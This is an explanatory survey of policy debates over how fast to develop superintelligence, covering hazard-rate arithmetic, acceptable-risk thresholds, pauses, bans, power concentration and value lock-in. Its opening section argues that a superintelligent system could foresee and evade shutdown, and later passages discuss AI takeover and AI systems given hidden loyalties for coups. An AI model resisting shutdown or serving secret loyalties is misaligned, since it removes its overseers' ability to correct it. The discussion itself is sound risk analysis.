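# Choosing a Careful Path to Superintelligence under Uncertainty

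## The choice between paths to superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it. Economists, philosophers and legislators argue over how fast they should go, whether they should stop at some point, and who should decide. A *path* is a course of development and deployment that settles those questions. The options range from full speed to a permanent ban. Choosing among them is hard because superintelligence could eliminate most disease and poverty, or it could cause humans to lose control of the future, and nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

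The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), described an intellect that greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every mathematician at mathematics and nothing else would not qualify. *Examining Popular Arguments* argues that safeguards that begin only once a superintelligence exists, such as switching it off or relying on its need for human-supplied resources, offer little protection, because such a broadly capable system would foresee the attempt and find resources elsewhere. This argument assumes that the system would have some motive to resist. If the argument is even partly right, most of the important decisions are made before the system exists.

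The *frontier* is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier companies build them. *Alignment* means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. *Catastrophe* covers both human extinction and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. People could survive a loss of control, so it matters which an author means. The economist Li Gan means only loss of control in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), while Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write about destruction up to and including extinction in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020).

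*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. At the limit, a system would design and develop its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions expect. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open safety problem. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible performance, compared with about 23 percent for two human researchers in roughly a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale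 models. The headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* indicates that outside critics doubt self-improvement is near. If they are wrong, anyone who wants to slow development will have less time to do it.

### What sets this transition apart

Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to think that superintelligence will need more than the kind of regulation governments already apply to drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence arrives this century. They then work out the direction in which each unusual circumstance of its arrival should push policy from many different starting points, without defending a political philosophy. They call the result a "vector field", by analogy with a map that has an arrow at every point. The resulting *desiderata*, or desirable properties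 of a path, concern efficiency, allocation, population and process.

One unusual circumstance is that the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. Another is how large those benefits could be. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew by a factor of 50 to 75, five percent of it would pay everyone alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, giving away a small share would do a great deal of good, so the important thing is that the people in control are at least slightly generous.

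Their discussion of speed is the most relevant to the choice of path. They use "expeditious progress" to mean both that safe superintelligence arrives eventually and that it arrives soon enough for people now alive to benefit. Someone who cares mainly about existing people, and who thinks superintelligence could lead to a cure for ageing, has a strong reason to want it within those people's lifetimes, while someone who gives great weight to later generations has less reason to hurry. Two people could therefore prefer different paths even if they agreed on every probability.

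Other circumstances make the transition hard to govern. Developers racing to be first may cut safety research and refuse delays for testing. Wealth and power may go mostly to whoever gets there first, or pass suddenly to people who have little of either today. Digital minds, if some of them can suffer, could be mistreated in vast numbers and out of sight. Officials would face unfamiliar technical and philosophical questions and have to settle them in much less time than an ordinary treaty takes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same complaint about timing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. Consent also becomes unreliable if a system can persuade nearly anyone to agree to whatever it proposes.

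These desiderata conflict with one another, and Bostrom and colleagues do not say how much of one to give up for another, so the desiderata do not determine which path to choose. For example, preventing a global disaster might, on their account, require intensive surveillance or a single world authority, which is hard to reconcile with their concern about concentrated power. The paper does give a list of criteria, besides the probability of extinction, for evaluating a path.

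### Five paths

The main options differ in when capability stops or slows, and in what would let it resume.

| Path | What it gains | What it exposes people to |
|---|---|---|
| **Full speed:** developers advance as fast as their resources allow | The earliest benefits; the largest lead over rivals | The least time for safety research before each advance |
| **Paced development:** capability keeps growing, but more slowly | Time to study and test each generation of models | A longer stay among imperfectly safe systems; a shrinking lead; later benefits |
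| **Fast development, then a pause before deployment:** developers build the system quickly and hold back its release | Safety work on the system that matters, with a fairly short delay | Accidents in training or internal use; theft; pressure to release early |
| **Moratorium until a condition holds:** development stops until, for example, developers can show that the next step is safe | No new dangers from more capable models while the halt lasts | Dangers from existing models; rivals who carry on; a condition that proves too weak or impossible to satisfy |
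| **Indefinite ban:** the law forbids superintelligence with no planned end | No superintelligence, and so no catastrophe from it, for as long as the ban works | Permanent loss of the benefits; secret development; heavy powers of enforcement |

In Gan's model, a company moving at full speed faces no regulation and keeps its usual division of computing power, with five percent still going to safety research. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue.

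Building fast and pausing late lets researchers study the dangerous system itself instead of guessing about it from weaker ones. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing includes a model in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one. But training and testing such a system may be dangerous even before any customer uses it.

The effect of a moratorium depends a good deal on what people do during it, and also on who takes part. In Gan's model, a pause builds protection if the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research, but not if all computing power goes to serving customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models mutual and one-sided pauses. In that model, if a leader pauses alone, a follower overtakes it after about 12 months. This figure illustrates the problem but should not count as a forecast, because it is largely an input: the model's calibration already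 assumes that the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he cites AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and his belief that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks pacing is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

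The paths can also follow one another. Developers might go at full speed up to some level of capability, pause there, and then proceed slowly.

### Hazard rates, and what slowing down changes

To compare paths that take different lengths of time, one needs a way to add up danger. The standard tool is the *hazard rate*: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard over every month of a path gives the cumulative hazard *H*. The probability *P* of catastrophe somewhere along the path is then

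P = 1 − e^(−H).

The formula follows from the chance of survival. In a very short interval of length *dt*, with hazard *h*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 − *h dt*. Multiplying these chances over the whole path gives e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly under 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

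At low levels of danger *H* and *P* are nearly the same, but at high levels *H* is much larger. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Spread evenly over 18 months, that would be roughly 0.08 a month.

Gan adopts Bostrom's distinction between two sources of hazard. *State hazard* accumulates with the time spent at a given level of capability. The longer a deployed model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* comes with each advance in capability, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Its size depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how long the move takes. Gan compares the two hazards to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up carries a risk and so does each stretch of the climb.

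Given this distinction, going slowly without making progress on safety makes the whole path to superintelligence more dangerous, because it lengthens exposure to state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. During a pause, nobody trains a stronger model, so no new step hazard arises, but the models already in use remain as dangerous as before, and developers must still take the remaining steps afterwards.

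A example with made-up numbers shows how much safety progress it takes to reverse this. Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes 18 months at full speed, that state hazard is 0.01 a month, and that all the steps together carry a hazard of 0.30. The cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, which gives a 38 percent chance of catastrophe. If the same path takes 36 months and researchers learn nothing in the extra time, state hazard doubles to 0.36, the total rises to 0.66, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 48 percent. But if research in the extra time halves both kinds of hazard, the total falls to 0.33 and the chance to 28 percent. The slower path is safer if research cuts both kinds of hazard by a little over a quarter.

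In Gan's model, step hazard does not depend directly on speed. Speed matters through safety research, because knowledge gained before a step lowers the hazard of every later AI model. Moving more slowly therefore reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time to learn something relevant.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

People choosing a path to superintelligence face *deep uncertainty*, which means that they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model that connects actions to results, or the value of the results. A life insurer can estimate the odds from records of millions of earlier lives and compare the average result of each choice, but there have been no earlier transitions to superintelligence to count. The people who must decide together also disagree about how AI systems will behave and about what they owe to future generations.

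Policymakers faced a milder form of this problem some years ago. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, observed that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while slow ones could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He thought a mature understanding of the risks might take decades of research, and recommended provisional safety practices that companies revise as they learn. That advice is better suited to recoverable mistakes than to situations where a single mistake could be final.

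The formula for *P* is exact, but most of its inputs are guesses. Gan's scenario puts the initial risk, meaning the danger on a full-speed path before any extra precautions, at 75 percent. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and there are no observations from which to estimate it. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because it depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. He writes that the risks can be very small with the right choices, but he gives no probability, and he runs a company that sells the technology. Still, he is right that the risk depends on the path, so an estimate of it means little without a description of that path.

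Safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, is no better known. A year of work that halves the hazard four times leaves a sixteenth of it, but if a year brings only one halving, a delay long enough to matter might take many years. In September 2026 Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well, and argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, as The Indian Express reported. Gan accepts that today's models make safety research more productive and sees this as a reason for optimism, but points out that nobody has measured how much hazard that research removes, so a regulator has to write the rules without knowing.

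The size of the benefits is also uncertain, though enthusiasts tend to treat it as settled. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level machine intelligence could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years, but they state that such claims are assumptions of their analysis. Anthropic thinks it possible but unlikely that progress will stall for lack of new ideas, chips or electricity. Even people who agree about the technology could disagree about the benefits, because the value of getting a cure for ageing ten years sooner depends on how they weigh present lives against future ones.

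The choice of path also depends on rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor. Amodei says American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, as WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These estimates are close to one another, but how a rival would respond to a slowdown is much harder to predict. The rival might slow down as well or try to take advantage, depending partly on what it expects the leader to do.

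### Why the question became practical in 2026

The choice between paths to superintelligence became a practical question in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including several chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the technical and governance tools to use it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. By late November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as WSOC-TV reported. On 30 November, Amodei published principles for legislation to slow the frontier,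 and OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which NDTV Profit described in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies that had competed mainly on speed were now proposing rules to slow down, but there was no agreed estimate of the risk those rules should reduce or the delay they would justify.

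## How much risk the benefits could justify

The risk of extinction that the benefits of superintelligence could justify depends on whose interests count and how one values the gains. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an *impersonal view* also counts people who may exist later. On either view, one has to decide how much better a very long or very rich life is than an ordinary one. Depending on the answers, the highest acceptable risk ranges from almost nothing to 97 percent.

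### Launching now or never

The 97 percent figure comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes the person-affecting view and begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He thinks a launch is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

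Without superintelligence, he estimates, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that rate indefinitely would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

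(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m0* be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (here 1/40) and *m1* the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (here 1/1,400). Let *q0* and *q1* be the value of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate *m* gives an average of 1/*m* further years, so life without superintelligence is worth *q0*/*m0* and life after a successful launch is worth *q1*/*m1*. Launching now is better than never launching if

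x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

If success adds only 20 years, *m1* is 1/60 and the threshold drops to 33 percent. Quality of life then matters a great deal, because if life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold doubles to 67 percent. With 1,400 years to gain, the same improvement raises it only from 97 to just under 99 percent.

The 97 percent figure also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom drops this assumption in his later models of timing, where he often discounts the future at 3 percent a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the threshold in the go/no-go model falls to 44 percent. He also lets each additional year add less value than the one before. Most people seem to value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling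 their remaining life and dying at once. The table applies his settings to the choice between now and never.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | 97% |
| 60 years, same quality | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, same quality, 3% discounting | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, 3% discounting | 72% |
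| 1,400 years, twice as good, 3% discounting, each extra year worth less | 61% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, whoever builds it. Their book calls for a global ban, and Bostrom cites it as his main opposition. If they are right, the risk exceeds every threshold in the table, and launching would not be justified even under Bostrom's model.

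All these thresholds compare launching now with never launching. A launch with a 50 percent risk might be better than no launch but still much worse than a launch five years later with a 10 percent risk. The thresholds also assume that nothing else will lengthen people's lives. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people with a person-affecting view should become afraid of extinction again, because they have much more to lose. If people had an even chance of getting their 1,400 years from ordinary medical progress, they could expect about 720 years without superintelligence, and the threshold would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

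### Counting future generations

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had worked out the implications of the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated how many people could live if civilization spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 biological humans, more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed. If advanced computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

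Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian who counts future people should put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict, even though the numbers seem to support the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what civilization could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

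But this argument does not support a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, and giving up advanced technology forever could do that. The impersonal view supports waiting for as long as waiting makes eventual success more likely.

*Astronomical Waste* already explained why the person-affecting view gives a different answer. For someone who cares only about existing people, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of those people's lives, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. Such a person may also have reason to hurry, and so has to weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off.

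### Economic growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. He imagines an AI technology that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, and works out how long society should run it. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

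How much risk the benefits could justify depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number γ (gamma). When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, extra consumption loses its value faster and well-being has a ceiling.

Suppose society runs the AI for *T* years. With growth rate *g* and yearly extinction risk δ, consumption reaches *c* = *c0*·e^(gT), where *c0* is consumption today, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume *c* forever. He then chooses the *T* that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being of the survivors. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

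δ · v(c) ≤ g,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss from another year of danger and the right side is the gain from another year of growth, both measured as shares of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable to them while extra money becomes less so. At some point they should stop.

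With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop running the AI when *v* reaches 10. Under log utility, that requires a 55-fold increase in consumption, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, *v* reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not run the AI in any of these cases, because the stopping point falls to a *v* of 5, which Americans have already passed. Jones says he made up both yearly risks, so the results show how sensitive the answer is to them but can't be used to decide how long to run a real system.

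In Jones's other model, society faces a single extinction risk when it adopts AI, instead of a yearly one. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
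| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth adds little to well-being when γ is 2 or 3. With γ at 2, current well-being in the model is 6 and the maximum is 7, so no amount of money could improve life by more than a sixth. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the added years directly offset a risk of death because both affect how long people live. The case for accepting high risks therefore depends mostly on medicine. On Jones's preferred assumptions, someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should accept a risk of only a few percent.

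Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, placing more weight on the future lowers the threshold from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to 91 percent, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because the two works compare different things. In Jones's model, a society that rejects AI now gives up its medical benefits forever, whereas *Astronomical Waste* considers a delay after which people can still have nearly all of them.

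Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden's extension of his model, includes pausing as an option. According to a 2025 correction, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### The dispute over counting only existing people

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper object that its choice of moral view determines the result before any modelling is done. If only the lifespans of existing people matter, and only AI can greatly lengthen them, then accepting a very large gamble follows almost automatically. They also object that existing people care about more than their own life-years. Parents want their children to live well, and many people want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they can understand. One critic gives the example of everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily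 to the end of their lives. Practically any politician would call that a catastrophe, but it would not count as bad in a calculation based only on the welfare of existing people.

Bostrom has replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He treats it as one element of a more complicated moral view and thinks it useful to work out each element's implications separately. He also argues that governments make decisions on an even narrower basis. They spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, they often leave debts to later generations, and they care relatively little about people in other countries. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for family to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for the sake of the young while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their parents.

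His point about governments shows that they do not weigh future people equally with present ones, but it does not show that they are indifferent to extinction. The difference matters because even a moderate concern for later generations changes the answer. Suppose someone values the survival of later generations at *F* years of life for each person now alive, and thinks those generations would do equally well with or without superintelligence. Launching now is then better than never launching if

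x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F).

If *F* is zero, the threshold is Bostrom's original 97 percent. It falls to 49 percent if later generations matter as much in total as the 1,400 years do, and to 9 percent if they matter ten times as much. The threshold would be higher if superintelligence also protected later generations from other dangers. Still, a person can value possible future people far less than existing people and reject most of the risks that the pure person-affecting calculation accepts.

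The person-affecting calculation is useful mainly as a response to the assumption that delay does no harm. It cannot determine how much risk is acceptable to a public that also cares whether humanity survives. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply support for any particular policy, but he does not attach this caveat to his comparison with surgery, which is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

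### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average can hide serious conflicts of interest. If superintelligence would give 20 more years each to a person with five years left to live and a person with 60, the first should accept an extinction risk of up to 80 percent and the second only 25 percent. If it would give both of them 1,400 years, both thresholds are above 95 percent. Their disagreement is then mostly about timing, because the person with 60 years left can wait for a safer launch, while the other will probably die before it happens.

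Income divides people in a similar way. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to risk their lives for a higher standard of living, since extra consumption is worth more to them. In his first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, a person with average American consumption should want no AI at all, while a person with half that consumption should want it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent.

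Bostrom uses such differences to argue for an earlier launch, based on *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight therefore makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are not better able to wait, even though they are younger on average. Their shorter life expectancy outweighs their youth, so they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

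Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 years adds little value. This view would favor the young, who could lose the rest of their 70 years in a failed launch, and would make the best launch date considerably later. He rejects it because old people who are tired of life may be tired of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not answer the related fairness argument that someone who has already lived 80 years has a weaker claim to more years than someone who has lived 20.

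The prioritarian argument also holds only if the benefits reach the people it gives priority to. In the go/no-go model everyone gets the longer life, and Bostrom leaves out most questions about how the gains would be distributed. If instead only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77 percent. But nine people in ten would face the risk of extinction and gain nothing, so no level of risk would be in their interest. The poor would probably be among them if access depended on money or on living in the right country.

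Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills, and Jones likewise treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of people. Each individual faces the same odds either way. But if the goal is to maximize average life expectancy, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call this monstrous, so a fair decision must consider more than average life expectancy. Jones observes that many people also think extinction is worse than an equal number of expected deaths, a view that would lower the acceptable risk further.

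### Consent to a shared risk

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient can look at her own odds and refuse the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide on a launch that exposes everyone to the danger, including people who would have refused. Some people may not want to live for centuries, and the strongest part of the case for taking the risk doesn't apply to them.

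Nobody could obtain the consent of everyone on Earth, though, and a decision to wait also affects people who never agreed to it. A dying person who wants to take the gamble would lose her only chance, and Bostrom is right that waiting is not safe for her. But ordinary morality treats killing someone as worse than failing to save them, while a life-expectancy calculation counts the two as equal. Anyone who accepts that distinction needs a stronger justification for launching than for waiting.

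The practical substitutes for individual consent are a decision by institutions accountable to the people at risk and a guaranteed share of the benefits. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued for such a share on grounds of fairness. A guaranteed share would give people who would otherwise gain less than the average a reason to accept some danger, if they could trust the guarantee before the launch. It would not let them refuse the risk, and an elected government could give that power only to its own citizens.

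## Good and bad outcomes besides extinction

Humanity could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still miss most of its potential benefits. A small group might seize power, or a few people might keep nearly all the gains. A society might commit itself permanently to bad values. If AI systems can suffer, humans might mistreat them in enormous numbers. Calculations of acceptable extinction risk usually ignore these outcomes and assume that things go well if humanity survives. Some measures that make extinction less likely also make these outcomes more likely, so the path with the lowest extinction risk may not be the best one.

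In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people may have to deal with all of this quickly. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably fit into a decade unless countries agree to slow down. They estimate that such a speedup would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, and that current trends point to at least a ten-billion-fold increase, though that figure depends on extrapolating the trends for ten years. If the estimate is right, governments would face decades' worth of new weapons and political upheaval at once.

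### Survival multiplied by quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, evaluates the future with two quantities. *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, through either extinction or permanent disempowerment. *F* is the expected quality of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A catastrophe counts as zero, so the expected value of the future is

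V = S × F.

The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), uses illustrative figures of 80 percent for survival and 10 percent for quality, which give an expected value of 8 percent. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. Improving quality from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as making survival certain.

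The table extends this example to a choice between paths. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Path | Chance of survival | Quality given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Slower, with power divided among many institutions | 90% | 12% | 10.8% |
| Slower, under one unchecked authority | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |

The path with the best chance of survival has the lowest value. It would beat full speed only if quality stayed above 8.4 percent.

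The argument depends heavily on *F* being small. In another essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this assumption with a model in which the value of the future is a product of independent factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how wisely they use resources in space. If each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2, and the average product of *N* factors is (1/2)^N, or about 3 percent for five factors. If the future's value were instead the average of the five factors, *F* would be 50 percent, so the low figure comes largely from multiplying them.

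*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as those with vast amounts of suffering. If nine in ten surviving futures are worth 10 percent and the tenth is worth minus 50 percent, average quality falls to 4 percent. If the average were negative, raising the chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse. MacAskill accepts that negative futures matter, but he expects them to be less common than missed opportunities and concentrates on the upside.

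### Seizure of power by a small group

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can disobey or change sides. AI could remove that dependence. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, considers AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Leaders could make a workforce of such systems loyal to themselves alone, or someone could give them secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could also keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Forethought thinks that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to attempt a coup, and that they could succeed even in established democracies.

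A coup of this kind would not require superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of one to arise before the risk of an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI systems to help powerful people seize control than to seize it alone. People could not rely on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, since the usurpers would control that system.

Concentrated power is not necessarily a catastrophe. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, anyone who predicts permanent harm has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that rulers could prevent correction by using their advantage in AI to secure their own position.

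A slower path generally helps here, because it makes a lead less valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which two economies both grow as e^(t²), but one is a unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. Keeping the growth rate from rising could therefore stop a lead of a few months from turning into dominance, and would give courts and legislatures more time to notice a plot.

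How developers slow down matters as much as how much they slow down. If they build quickly and pause before deployment, only a few insiders can use the world's most capable system during the pause, which is one of the conditions for a coup. Another plan is to give one country or project a long lead so that it has time to go slowly. MacAskill takes this plan seriously but warns that it could create a single, extremely powerful entity. He prefers versions that divide power among companies in the leading country, among a coalition of democracies, or across a fully global project. Enforcing a pause could also give governments dangerous new powers.

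### Lock-in of mistaken values

*Value lock-in* happens when the range of values that powerful people or AI systems might ever hold shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. In the past, death, rebellion and new technology eventually undermined every regime. MacAskill, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a dominant government could escape all three. It would train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that system authority over automated police and armed forces. It would store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

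A regime would not need all of this on the first day. It might secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could work because a regime has some chance of lasting forever if its hazard of losing power falls fast enough for the total over all time to stay finite. For example, if the cumulative hazard were 0.1 over the first period and halved in each later one, the total would be 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and the regime would have an e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, chance of lasting forever.

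Lock-in could happen without a tyrant if parents chose their children's values and companies chose those of AI systems, so that each generation passed on the moral errors of its time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls one possible result a "desired dystopia". According to *What is lock-in?*, its inhabitants want the world they have, but they are misguided, and that world falls far short of what they could have achieved.

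A slower path probably reduces this danger, since people could debate the relevant choices before the technology to make them permanent exists. But delay does not automatically improve people's values. MacAskill suspects that the world is more democratic today than it would usually be if history were rerun. If so, a long delay also risks leaving less democratic governments in charge when superintelligence arrives.

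### An unfair division of the gains

If AI and robots replace most workers, most income will go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this ownership is already more unequal than income. A leading company or country could extend its advantage by claiming energy and minerals in space before anyone else could reach them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, includes a warning that poorer countries are especially vulnerable because AI infrastructure is concentrated in richer ones.

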